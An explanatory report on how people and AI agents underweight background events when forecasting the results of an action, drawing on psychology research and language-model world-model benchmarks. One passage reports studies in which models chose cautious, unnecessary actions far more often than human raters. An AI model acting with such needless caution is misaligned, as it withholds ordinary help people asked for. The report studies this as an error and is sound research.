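# Neglect of Background Events When AI Agents Predict the Consequences of Their Actions

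## What it means to neglect background events

Neglect of background events is a forecasting error. Someone predicting the result of an action focuses on the action and gives too little weight to other things that will affect the result, even though the information needed to weigh them was available or easy to get. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives several everyday examples. A doctor prescribes a drug, but the illness keeps developing and the patient may miss doses between visits. A bidder in an online auction makes an offer and loses the lead when someone else bids. People make this error often enough that psychologists have named it focalism. AI agents may make it too, since many of them choose actions by predicting their consequences.

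### Agents and world models

*The Shadow Self* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and takes actions to achieve specific goals. A language-model agent uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to reason and decide. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes such an agent as working in a loop, in which the model observes its surroundings, plans a step, calls a tool or takes some other action, receives feedback, and starts again.

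An agent uses a world model to predict what a step will do before taking it. In the definition given by *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the agent sees only part of the environment's state. When the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A world model is the agent's internal representation of that process. It can be a separately trained system or the language model itself, prompted to predict what would happen next. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes world models from ordinary prediction by their dependence on action: a world model predicts what would follow if the agent took a given action. It covers only the futures that matter for the decision, not all observable variation. No agent could model everything, but a model that omits most of the world may leave out something that matters.

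The usual notation makes background events easy to overlook. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which concerns a language model that simulates software environments such as terminals and phone screens, defines the predicted next observation as a function of the instructions, the past observations and the agent's actions, with no symbol for anything else that might happen. This is complete for an environment that changes only when the agent acts. Classical AI planning went further and assumed that a planner could predict the state after an action completely and with certainty. *Planning with External Events* (2013) set out to relax that assumption.

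A formula can account for other events without having a separate term for them. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) defines exogenous events as changes beyond the decision maker's control, whether natural processes or other agents' actions. In its example, a robot moves between rooms in an office, and at each step mail arrives in the mailroom with probability 0.2. An explicit-event model lists the mail's arrival as a separate event with its own probability, while an implicit-event model includes it in the effects of the move, so that afterward the robot is in the next room and, with probability 0.2, there is new mail. Only the combined effect matters for choosing an action.

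A forecaster can allow for a background event without mentioning it. A shopkeeper who expects to sell "about 90" next week may have taken account of every such event without naming any. Failing to mention an event is therefore only weak evidence of neglect. The forecast must also be wrong in the way that leaving the event out would make it.

### The formula

In this report, the focal action is the action whose consequences the agent is predicting. A background event is anything else that affects the outcome, including other actors' moves, even those the focal action provokes. Many papers use the term "exogenous event", usually for events that the agent did not cause. The baseline is what would happen if the agent did not take the focal action. An outcome forecast is a prediction of how things will stand after the action, and an effect estimate is a prediction of the difference between that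 outcome and the baseline.

Write H for the history the agent has seen, a for the focal action, b for the background events and O for the outcome. Then

P(O | H, a) = Σ_b P(b | H, a) · P(O | H, a, b)

Ni and colleagues use this equation with b standing for the other actors' moves, but here b covers every kind of background event. To get the probability of an outcome, the forecaster estimates how likely it would be under each way the background might turn out, including the case where nothing happens. The forecaster then weights each estimate by P(b | H, a), the chance of that case, and adds the results.

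Complete neglect replaces those weights with a certainty. The forecaster gives probability 1 to the case in which nothing else happens and 0 to every other, and the sum collapses to a single term:

P(O | H, a) = P(O | H, a, nothing else happens)

This is the static-world assumption, that nothing changes except through the agent's own actions. Under this assumption, the office robot would always predict that it will end up next door with no new mail. Fernbach and Rehder, in *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference*, describe the same shortcut in human reasoning. To judge how likely an effect is, a person should multiply the strength of each alternative cause by the probability that it is present, but can save effort by setting that probability to zero. Neglect can also be partial. A forecaster who gives a likely event a probability of 0.1 includes it but gives it too little weight.

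A forecaster can independently misjudge the other factor, P(O | H, a, b), which describes how the world responds to the action and the background event together. Their combined effect is not always the sum of their separate effects. Boutilier and colleagues imagine a robot that lifts one side of a table with a glass of water on it. The water spills if either side is lifted alone, but the glass stays upright if both sides rise at once. A forecaster who fully expects something else to lift the other side, and still predicts a spill, is wrong about the physics, so a reminder of the background event will not correct the error.

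### A shop, a season and a rival

Suppose an agent runs a shop that sells 100 units a week, and is considering a price cut that would add 15 units. The season ends this week, which will reduce sales by 20 units. There is also a 0.6 probability that a rival shop will cut its price too, which would reduce sales by another 10.

An agent that neglects the background forecasts sales of 100 + 15 = 115. If the rival cuts, sales will actually be 100 + 15 − 20 − 10 = 85; if not, they will be 95. Weighting these by 0.6 and 0.4 gives the correct expectation of 89. The agent's forecast is 26 units too high, and if it orders stock based on that forecast, it will be left with a surplus.

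The error in the effect estimate depends on why the rival cuts its price. If the rival would have cut its price anyway, the baseline is 100 − 20 − 6 = 74, and the agent's price cut adds 15, as the neglectful agent estimated. If the rival cuts its price only in response, the baseline is 80 and the agent's price cut adds 9.

| | Rival cuts anyway | Rival cuts only in response |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sales with the price cut | 89 | 89 |
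| Baseline | 74 | 80 |
| True effect | +15 | +9 |
| Neglectful outcome forecast | 115 | 115 |
| Neglectful effect estimate | +15 | +15 |

In the right-hand column, neglect makes both predictions wrong. If the owner wants a price cut only when it brings at least 12 extra units, the agent will recommend a cut it should have advised against.

An agent can also predict the outcome correctly but get the effect of its action wrong. An agent that correctly forecasts sales of 89 units and then compares them with this week's 100 will conclude that the price cut reduces sales by 11 units. It has accounted for the season and the rival in predicting sales after the cut, but not in estimating sales without the cut.

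The left-hand column is harmless for some purposes. In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) proved that if the agent's actions cannot influence how part of the environment changes, and that part contributes its own separate amount to the reward, then the total value of a situation is the sum of two values. No choice of actions can alter the first, while the second depends on what the agent does, so any policy that is best for the second is best for the whole. An agent that wants to sell as many units as possible, and whose rival will cut its price regardless, can therefore ignore both the season and the rival and still choose correctly.

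However, the condition that the contributions simply add is easy to break. Suppose the shop cares about profit instead of units, and the price cut reduces its margin from $7 a unit to $6. The neglectful agent compares 7 × 100 = $700 without the cut to 6 × 115 = $690 with it, and leaves the price alone. The true expected profits are 7 × 74 = $518 without the cut and 6 × 89 = $534 with it, so the agent should have cut the price. It correctly estimated how many more units would sell with the cut, but still made the wrong decision because the cut reduces profit by $1 on every unit sold, and the number of units sold depends on the background.

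### Errors that resemble neglect

Missing a background event is ignorance rather than neglect if the agent had no way to know about it. If a water main bursts outside the shop on Tuesday, Monday's forecast was not neglectful for leaving it out. An agent can still neglect an event it is uncertain about. The shop agent cannot know whether the rival will cut its price, but if the rival's past behaviour puts the chance at 0.6, a forecast that treats it as zero is neglectful, even in a week when the rival happens to do nothing.

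General overconfidence is harder to separate from neglect of background events. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents how likely they were to complete a task, and some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found systematic overconfidence, although the models were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't. The gap between 22% and 77% could arise because the agents left out something in their surroundings or because they misjudged their own skill.

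Overconfidence about success always biases a forecast toward success, whereas neglecting a background event biases it in the direction opposite to the event's effect, which may be up or down. A shop agent that forgets Christmas, for example, will forecast too few sales in December. Fernbach and Rehder describe earlier experiments in which people judged how likely an effect was given one cause. People ignored the other causes that could have produced the effect, so their estimates were too low, an error that did not come from optimism.

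Side effects of the action also need to be distinguished from background events. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that turns on a tap over a sink with a cup in it. The tap being on is the direct result of the action. The paper counts the cup filling as an environment-driven change, meaning one produced by the world's own dynamics. But it is a side effect of the action, because the cup would have stayed empty had the agent done nothing, and no other actor had to decide anything. A forecaster who misses it has failed to think the action through. If the tap had already been running while the agent did something else, the cup filling would have been a background event. Experiments on environment-driven changes can therefore mix side effects with background events, and separating them requires checking what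 would have happened in the baseline.

### A test for neglect

A wrong forecast shows little by itself. To count an error as neglect, three things should hold:

1. The information was available. It was in the prompt or the history, or the forecaster already knew it, or a cheap look-up would have supplied it.
2. The forecaster did not use it, or gave it clearly too little weight.
3. Accuracy rises when someone draws attention to the event without giving any new information.

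The shop agent's records might contain three years of weekly sales, with a drop at the end of every season. The agent forecasts sales of 115 for next week. When someone asks it to consider what else will change that week, it lowers the forecast to around 90. The records were the same both times, so the agent had the information it needed for the first forecast but did not use it.

Available information includes more than the text in front of the forecaster. Fernbach and Rehder distinguish between failing to retrieve relevant knowledge from memory and ignoring knowledge that is readily at hand. Both count as neglect here, as does failing to look something up when doing so takes almost no effort. Hayes, Hawkins and Newell (2015), in *Why do people fail to consider alternative hypotheses in judgments under uncertainty?*, asked participants to diagnose a disease from a rash and let them choose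 which facts to see by clicking on coloured rectangles. Only 41% chose any fact about an alternative explanation.

Researchers can also look for the information inside a language model. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied questions with an unstated practical requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, when the car has to be there to be washed. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of two models, and it identified whether the requirement applied with 94.5% accuracy for one and 88% for the other. Yet both models missed the requirement in roughly a quarter of their answers. The classifier may have relied partly on differences in wording between the questions, so the result is weaker evidence that the models knew the requirement than the paper's title suggests. The method can still help researchers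 distinguish between a model that lacks a fact and one that fails to act on it.

The third condition needs the most care, because a hint can improve a forecast for the wrong reason. If the reminder simply makes the shop agent more pessimistic, its forecast will fall closer to 89 and look like a recovery from neglect. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in the car-wash questions. A model that answers "drive" may have inferred that the car must come along, or it may just favour driving as the safe answer. To distinguish the two, the study paired each question with one in which a small change removed the requirement. Across 100 such pairs, ten models chose the cautious action in 12% to 39% of trials where it was unnecessary, compared with 10% for human raters. Prompts did not always help. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most salient resource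 was missing raised its rate of needless caution by 31 percentage points and barely changed its accuracy on the original questions. These questions test hidden requirements rather than background events, but the same check works for the shop agent. If it gets the reminder in a week when no season is ending, its forecast should not change.

In a second control, Li, Krishnan and Padman compared a hint stating the requirement with a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place. If the neutral sentence helps as much, the hint's content had no effect.

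How specific a hint may be is a matter of judgment. In the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the share of people who looked at the alternative stayed at 42% after a general remark that several diseases could cause the rash, but rose to 70% after a hint that named one other disease. A forecaster that already has the sales records learns no new fact from "remember that the season is ending", but it does learn which of many facts matters. An improvement after a general question such as "what else will change?" is therefore clearer evidence of neglect than an improvement after a pointed one. When no hint helps, the forecaster may still be ignoring the event, or it may be unable to work out the event's consequences.

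Giving a forecaster new facts does not meet the condition. Ni and colleagues compared predictions made with and without the other actors' recorded future moves, in experiments on the board game Diplomacy and the betting market Polymarket. The difference measures how much knowing those moves helps a forecaster, but part of it reflects ignorance rather than neglect, since no one could have known all the moves in advance.

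## How human forecasters neglect background events

Psychologists have studied this error in people since the 1970s. Depending on the task, people leave out later events, past cases, the strength of their rivals, or other causes of the same outcome. Each omission has been studied separately, and not all of the results show a bias toward optimism.

### Focalism

Focalism is the tendency to think too much about one future event and too little about everything else that will be going on at the time. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) studied it in *Focalism* by asking college football fans how happy they would be after a game. Predicting the effects of an event like this has the same structure as predicting the effects of one's own action, because other events also affect the outcome. A fan's mood on Monday depends on both Saturday's result and whatever else happens on Monday.

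In the first experiment, 88 fans at two Virginia universities predicted how they would react to a win and to a loss, one to two months before the schools played each other. About half of them first completed a "diary" for a date two or three days after the game, which the researchers presented as a separate study. They estimated how many hours they would spend on ten ordinary activities, such as classes and meals, and then wrote down what they expected to be doing each hour. Compared with the other fans, they predicted that the result would affect their happiness less over the next three days and that they would think about the game less. The diary reduced both the predicted joy after a win and the predicted misery after a loss, so it did not just make people more pessimistic.

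The more moderate predictions also seem to have been more accurate. When Wilson and colleagues followed 263 fans over five weeks of another season, the fans were no happier on the Monday or Tuesday after a win than after a loss. Some of them listed what they had been thinking about that day, and only 3 of 283 answers mentioned the game. A third experiment compared predicted and actual happiness in the same 27 people, on a nine-point scale. Fans who had not completed the diary expected to be 1.43 points above their starting level after a win, but the day after their team won they were 0.14 points below it. Fans who had completed the diary predicted a rise of 0.08 points and ended up 0.54 below. The error was 1.57 points without the diary and 0.62 with it, although with so few participants this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.10).

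The fans could not have foreseen most of what would happen to them that week. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a professor whose car battery dies a week after a tenure decision. But a forecaster can know that something will compete for the professor's attention without predicting the dead battery. Even an undated diary about a "typical" weekday halved the happiness that students expected to feel after a hypothetical victory in a war, from 2.16 points above their starting level to 1.08. The students already knew what a weekday was like, so this result fits the definition of neglect well.

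Later research has narrowed the finding. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) challenged the evidence that people overestimate the intensity of their future emotions, partly because of how the questions were worded. When people imagine a football defeat and are then asked how they will feel "in general", they mostly take the question to mean how they will feel when thinking about the defeat. After the game, researchers ask how happy they are these days without mentioning football. The forecast looks exaggerated because the two answers measure different things.

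*When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) reports studies of 643 students receiving exam grades and 706 US citizens after the 2016 presidential election, in which different features of emotion were measured separately. People predicted the intensity of their emotions more accurately than how often they would feel them or how much the event would affect their overall mood. Further experiments traced the errors about frequency to changes in how often people thought about the event. Focalism therefore holds in a narrower form, in which people know fairly well how a defeat will feel but underestimate how often other things will take their mind off it.

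### The inside view and the planning fallacy

People also underestimate how long their own projects will take, an error that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979 and that psychologists call the planning fallacy. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example from Kahneman's time on a team developing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how many months the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years, and thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

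The expert knew about the other teams when making the first estimate but did not use that knowledge. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, attribute such errors to an "inside view", in which people treat a problem as unique and base their forecast on their plan for it. Someone taking the "outside view" asks instead how similar cases turned out.

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested this explanation and found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. When making predictions, they focused on their plans for the task instead of relevant past experience, and they explained that experience in ways that made it seem less relevant. In one result, quoted in Changing Minds' *Planning fallacy*, students expected to take an average of 33.9 days to complete a thesis and actually took 55.5. People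 make this error even though they realize that similar tasks took longer in the past (*Backward planning*), so it counts as neglect rather than ignorance.

Past cases are evidence about the combined effect of all background events. The seven to ten years that other curriculum teams needed already included whatever illnesses, resignations and delays those teams had. In the previous section's formula, someone taking the outside view estimates P(O | H, a) directly from how often each outcome occurred, without listing the possible backgrounds, while someone taking the inside view tries to calculate the sum one background at a time and leaves most of them out.

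The planning fallacy involves neglecting past experience, while focalism involves neglecting other upcoming events. Wilson and colleagues point out that a student could estimate more realistically how long an essay will take by remembering how long earlier essays took, or by thinking about the other assignments due that week and a visit from parents. The second method, which addresses focalism, works even for someone who has never written an essay.

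Some planners deliberately understate costs and overstate demand to win funding, so an optimistic plan is not always evidence of neglect. Flyvbjerg reports that rail projects cost an average of 44.7% more than forecast and attract 51.4% fewer passengers, but these figures do not measure how much of the error comes from honest oversight.

### Competition neglect

In 1999, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied a different omission by letting participants choose whether to enter a contest decided by either skill or chance. Too many people entered when skill decided the winners, especially among those who knew when they volunteered for the experiment that skill would matter. In *Overconfidence*, Collins attributes this to what Camerer and Lovallo call "reference group neglect". The volunteers seemed to forget that the other participants had also volunteered because they thought they were good.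 Someone who knows more about sport than 80% of the public may be only average among people who signed up for a sports quiz.

The omitted background event here is how well the other entrants perform. A participant can know how many rivals there are and still make this error by misjudging how strong they will be.

Neglecting rivals can make people too cautious as well as too bold. Collins describes an experiment by Don Moore and colleagues (2007) in which people deciding whether to start a business gave too much weight to their own circumstances and too little to their competitors. Too many entered when the industry looked easy, and too few when it looked hard. People who overlook that a hard market is also hard for their competitors will stay out of markets where they could have competed.

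### Other causes of the same effect

People may also forget that something else could produce the outcome they are predicting. Suppose depression alone would make 70% of patients lethargic, and other causes would independently make 20% lethargic. The chance that a depressed patient is lethargic is then 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 76%. If a doctor has ruled out all other causes, it falls to 70%. A forecaster who neglects the other causes will answer 70% in both cases.

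*Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* (Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman, 2010) reports three experiments in which participants either predicted an effect from its cause or diagnosed a cause from its effect. Some questions left other causes possible, while others stated that there were none. In diagnosis, ruling out other causes should raise the estimated probability of the cause, because nothing else could explain the effect.

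| Average rating | Prediction, other causes possible | Prediction, other causes ruled out | Diagnosis, other causes possible | Diagnosis, other causes ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health practitioners, a patient's symptoms (1–10) | 6.9 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Students, actions and goals (0–100) | 59.2 | 58.8 | 54.7 | 83.3 |
| Students, causes passing on a property (0–100) | 74.7 | 75.8 | 69.3 | 93.9 |

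The predictions barely changed when other causes were ruled out, but the diagnoses rose every time. In the two student experiments, diagnoses, but not predictions, also depended on how strong the other causes were. This counts against the objection that people notice the difference more easily in diagnosis because the correct difference is large for diagnoses and small for predictions.

Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people predict by imagining how the given cause would produce the effect, which they can do without thinking of any other cause. When they diagnose, they have to compare possible explanations. Some participants may also have taken the prediction question to ask how likely the patient was to be lethargic *because of* depression. Fernbach and colleagues consider this unlikely but cannot exclude it.

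### When neglect makes forecasts too low

Fernbach and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who is too pessimistic about future job prospects, judging them from current research and forgetting that later research will help too. The same student might be too optimistic about when they will finish the current project because they overlook possible obstacles.

Focalism can also lead people to underestimate how bad they will feel. Heather Lench, Martin Safer and Linda Levine (2011) compared how people expected to feel about a romantic break-up with how they actually felt. People who reported their feelings on Valentine's Day felt worse than predicted, compared with people who reported them a week earlier, because they thought about the break-up more often. In a second study, people underestimated how bad they would feel about losing a prize when their surroundings forced them to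 focus on the loss.

The football fans had ignored a context that would distract them from the game, whereas these people ignored one that would remind them of their loss. Expecting a milder reaction would therefore have made their forecasts less accurate.

### Correcting the forecasts

Reminding people of other events, as the diary did, takes little effort but only partly corrects their predictions. Judging by how fans felt in the later studies, those who completed the diary in the first football experiment still overestimated how much the game would affect them. Wilson and colleagues also doubt that thinking about an ordinary day would much improve predictions of how it would feel to win the lottery or become paralyzed.

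Flyvbjerg turns the outside view into a procedure he calls reference class forecasting. The forecaster identifies a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within that distribution. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2012) gives the example of estimating how long a thesis will take. A student could find out how long 10 to 15 students in last year's class took and use the average.

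Even a brief reminder of such information can change a forecast. Flyvbjerg describes an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. Students in a second group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and they rated themselves 20% lower on average. Both groups already knew the scores, so the questions added no information. But a general loss of confidence could also have lowered the ratings.

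Reference class forecasting has several limits:

- The class must be broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, and a new technology may have no good precedents.
- Past cases cannot reveal an outcome more extreme than any that has happened before.
- A better method does not help if the forecaster wants the forecast to be wrong, as when cities compete for rail funding.

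The method also relies on past outcomes, so it can forecast an outcome but cannot estimate the action's effect on it. If sales fell after ten earlier price cuts, the shop owner from the previous section can expect them to fall again, but still does not know what they would have been without the cuts. To estimate that, the owner also needs sales figures from similar weeks in which the price stayed the same.

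Fernbach and colleagues propose a third correction, turning the prediction into a diagnosis. Instead of asking whether a price cut will raise sales, the owner could imagine that sales have risen and ask how likely it is that the price cut was responsible. Their experiments show that people consider other causes when answering a diagnostic question, but they did not test whether answering one improves a later prediction.

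Asking people for more detailed predictions can make some of their predictions less accurate. Kelly (2015), in *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, ran 19 experiments in which 10,895 people made predictions about 724 professional sports games. People who predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, became worse at predicting which team would win. They gave less weight to useful information, probably because the details brought to mind facts that were less useful. Kelly ruled out inattention, fatigue and thinking too hard as explanations.

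This does not contradict the diary results, since the diary drew attention away from the game, while Kelly's questions drew it toward the game's details. But it means a longer, more detailed scenario is not necessarily a better forecast. A planner who describes every step of a project in detail may pay less attention to how long such projects usually take.

### What this suggests about language models

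Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may learn to forecast as people do. Someone writing a project plan usually describes the intended steps and says little about events that could interrupt them, such as a colleague falling ill. If models learn this habit, their predictions should change too little when a prompt rules out causes other than their own actions, and should improve when a question draws attention to the rest of the situation.

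But the training text also contains accident reports, sports statistics and psychologists' papers about the planning fallacy, from which a model could learn to avoid the error. Developers then train models further, which may strengthen or weaken the tendencies they started with. Some explanations of human neglect may not apply to models either. People find it hard to think of alternative causes, whereas a language model can list twenty in seconds. However, it may not list them unless asked, or may not use the list in its forecast.

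Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take but not how long other people's would. It is unclear which result applies to an AI agent predicting the outcome of its own plan, because the agent might behave like the person who made the plan or like an observer reading about it. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same plan twice, once presented as its own and once as someone else's, and comparing the forecasts.

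## Processes that run without the agent

Some background events, such as water heating, food spoiling or a download continuing, happen without any action by the agent or anyone else. Early AI planning programs left out such processes by design. Language models have no built-in rule to do this, so only experiments can show whether they also leave these processes out.

### The static-world assumption

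STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, represented the world as a list of facts. It described each action by the facts that had to be true beforehand, the facts the action added and the facts it deleted. To predict the result of an action, the program made those additions and deletions and copied everything else unchanged. If a robot carried a box into the next room, the program updated the locations of the robot and the box and kept every other fact.

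This was a practical answer to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. In formal logic, a statement of what an action changes doesn't imply that everything else stays the same, so someone has to add that moving a box does not change the color of the walls. With 20 actions and 100 facts, that could take nearly 2,000 statements. STRIPS replaced them with a single rule that a fact persists unless an action changes it. The rule is usually right because most facts don't change during most actions.

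A planner that predicts changes only from the listed effects of the agent's actions fails when something else changes a fact. Suppose a robot switches on a kettle and then chops vegetables. If the planner lists only "the kettle is on" as the effect of the switch, it predicts cold water however long the chopping takes. If it also lists "the water is hot", it predicts hot water immediately, even if someone unplugs the kettle a second later.

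*ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains how planning languages gradually came to represent such processes. Classical PDDL, the standard language for writing planning problems, treats actions as instantaneous. Version 2.1 gave actions a duration, and an extension called PDDL+ added processes and events that run without the agent. But someone still has to write the processes down for the planner.

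A language model could reproduce the static-world assumption without anyone intending it. It might copy the previous state of the world and change only what the action affects when asked to predict the next state.

### GPT-4 and the running tap

Wang and colleagues tested for this in text games by splitting each step of a game in two:

s_act = F_act(c, s, a)

s′ = F_env(c, s_act)

Here c is a description of the game and its rules, s is the current state and a is the action. F_act gives the direct result of the action. F_env gives what the world does next, and takes no action as input. In the earlier example of the tap and the cup, F_act accounts for the tap turning on and F_env accounts for the cup filling.

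The researchers modified 31 games to record the state between the two halves of each step. They followed a winning play-through of each game and also tried every valid action that departed from it by one step, which gave 76,369 transitions. The test used 2,954 of these. For each type of action, it included up to ten transitions in which the action changed the state and up to ten in which it did not. Without some such balancing, a forecaster could score well by always predicting "no change".

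GPT-4 received the true state before each prediction. In most settings it also received written rules for the game, including how each object changes over time. Its best score on real changes was 77.1% for action-driven steps and 49.7% for environment-driven steps. Those two figures come from different settings, but the gap appears in all six:

| Rules in the prompt | Form of the answer | Action-driven changes correct | Environment-driven changes correct |
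|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4 | Full state | 76.1% | 44.1% |
| Written by GPT-4 | Differences only | 75.2% | 49.7% |
| Written by a person | Full state | 77.1% | 38.6% |
| Written by a person | Differences only | 68.4% | 22.2% |
| None | Full state | 70.8% | 24.4% |
| None | Differences only | 67.7% | 22.3% |

The result closest to neglect came when GPT-4 had to predict the effects of the action and the environment's own changes together. It concentrated on the effects of the action and left some properties at their old values, although it had updated them correctly when asked about the environment alone. This happened even though the combined prompt contained the rules, an example of a change over time and an explicit note that states may change over time.

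That nearly meets the test for neglect, but the narrower question also included the true state after the action, which GPT-4 had to work out for itself in the combined task. Knowing that the tap is on makes it easier to predict that the cup fills. A cleaner test would use only processes that the action does not affect, such as a pan heating on the stove while the agent picks up a cup. The state after the action would then add no information about the pan.

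### Whether environment steps are just harder

GPT-4 may also have done worse on environment-driven steps because they require more arithmetic and science. Its errors were concentrated on properties such as temperature, how long food has been above its safe temperature, and whether a bulb in a circuit lights up. It handled most simple yes-or-no properties well. Actions often change these properties, as when the agent opens a door, whereas processes such as heating change a quantity at each step.

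The difficulty of the arithmetic probably accounts for part of the gap in the table, but it explains the both-at-once result less well. A forecaster who forgets that a pan is heating leaves its temperature at 20 degrees, while one who gets the sum wrong writes 27 instead of 25. Wang and colleagues counted these errors separately and found that the unaltered values were the ones that became more common when GPT-4 had to predict both halves together. The property and the arithmetic were the same in both tasks, so the arithmetic cannot by itself explain why GPT-4 more often left the property unchanged.

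GPT-4 might have neglected background events because the task required too much work at once. It had to write out the new state without reasoning first, and the combined task required two calculations in one answer. A model that drops background events because it runs out of capacity still gives them too little weight, but more room to reason might be enough to correct this.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the study used a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and accuracy was already rising quickly. When given human-written rules and asked to give the full state, GPT-4 predicted 38.6% of environment-driven changes correctly, while the older GPT-3.5 predicted 12.5%.

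### Language world models in 2026

Developers now train language models specifically to simulate environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, phones, browsers and other software. These models reason at length before predicting, and they must sometimes predict events that happen while the agent does nothing. In one terminal example, the agent starts to download a code repository, then sends an empty command and waits three seconds. The correct prediction is that the download has finished.

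The benchmark released with these models does not score such changes separately. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses the benchmark to evaluate its own simulator, lists the five scores as format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. A model that missed every background process would lose marks, but the scores would not show why.

Trace2Env, a simulator built by Long and colleagues, is mainly designed to keep track of what the agent has done. For example, if the agent deletes a file, an attempt to read it many turns later should fail. Trace2Env learns how an environment behaves from records of past interactions. It leaves out any effect whose cause is ambiguous, which is a sensible precaution against learning false rules. But if a scheduled backup changes a file, the cause might well look ambiguous in a record of the agent's commands. Leaving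 out such changes could therefore bring back a version of the static-world assumption.

Models also miss many changes that the agent does cause. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 400 tool calls from 167 simulated software environments, along with the complete current state and the code of each tool. When a call changed nothing, the models predicted the resulting state correctly 99% to 100% of the time. When it changed something, they were right 10% to 23% of the time. One wrong item made a whole answer count as wrong, and the models answered without extended reasoning. But many of the errors were large. When a call changed five or more items, many models predicted no change at all.

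Every change scored in that experiment came from the tool call, so neglect of background events cannot explain the errors. A model that predicts no change too often will miss background events as well as other changes, and may also overestimate the probability that a market price stays the same. An experiment shows that a model neglects background events in particular only if the model misses them more often than equally complicated changes caused by the action.

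### Scoring the world on its own

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing a separate score in *World Agent*. They wrote six scenarios, including a town just before an outbreak and a leaking space station, and built a program that computes exactly how each one develops. Eight models made predictions in two modes. In the first, nobody intervened and the models received no feedback. In the second, each model controlled one character, and with each action it predicted everything that would change before its next decision. It then saw what happened.

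The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and both missed and invented changes lower it. A prediction counts as correct only if it has the right item and the right new value. A forecaster who predicted no changes would score zero.

| What the model predicts | Score with detailed rules | Score with brief descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Changes when nobody intervenes | 0.24–0.72 | 0.03–0.15 |
| Which rules take effect when nobody intervenes | 0.53–0.71 | 0.28–0.50 |
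| All changes after the model's own action | 0.40–0.64 | 0.16–0.53 |

None of the models assumed that nothing would change on its own. With detailed rules, five of the eight scored between 0.56 and 0.72 on changes that nobody caused. Scores are much lower in the right-hand column, mostly because the brief descriptions left out some of the numbers. A model could often tell that a leak would lower the pressure but had no way to work out the new reading.

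In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to forecast quantities in a strategy game, such as the size of each civilization's economy and army, as the game ran on without intervention. All eleven did better than a forecast that extended recent trends, scoring between 0.03 and 0.37 on a scale where the trend forecast scores 0 and the estimated ceiling is 0.68.

Forecasting what happens when the model does nothing does not test neglect, though, because there is no action to draw attention away from everything else. The version in which the model acts is more relevant, but Chen and colleagues scored the effects of the action and the background changes together. The two versions are also hard to compare because the models saw the true state after each step in only one of them.

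One comparison comes closer to testing for neglect. While controlling a character, the models also had to propose a plan and predict the state of the world 48 time units later. They scored between 0.09 and 0.23. When they forecast the same length of time with no intervention, their scores near the start of a scenario averaged 0.68 with detailed rules and 0.27 with brief descriptions. Overlooking the spreading outbreak while planning would produce a drop like this. But the models also had to predict the plan's effects, and they received different rules in the two modes. They also made many of the planned forecasts from later points in the scenario, when more was going on.

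The same program can replay any interval with the character waiting instead of acting, which shows the changes that would have happened anyway. Researchers could settle the question by scoring those changes separately and checking whether a model predicts them less accurately when the character acts than when it waits.

### Learning the world's processes separately

The robot planner built by Liang and colleagues describes a scene by simple facts, such as whether a jug is full, and learns two kinds of causal process that change those facts. One kind is the robot's own skills, and the other starts by itself whenever its conditions hold. For example, the planner learned that a jug under a running tap fills after about 33 time steps, and that a full jug on a lit burner becomes hot after about 18.

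Facts still tend to persist, but only as a default that a process can override. Suppose a fact is currently false and a process is due to make it true. The probability that it becomes true is

e^W / (e^W + e^F)

where W is the strength of the process and F is the strength of the tendency to stay the same. The planner learns both from experience. If F is 3 and no process is acting, the fact stays false with probability e³ / (e³ + 1), or about 0.95. If a process with strength 6 comes due, the fact becomes true with probability 0.95. A planner that has never learned the process will be 95% confident that nothing will change at exactly the moment when change is 95% likely.

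To learn a process, the system finds the moments when facts changed and groups those in which the same facts changed. A language model proposes conditions that might have caused each group of changes, and the system keeps the proposal that best balances simplicity with fit to the recorded experience.

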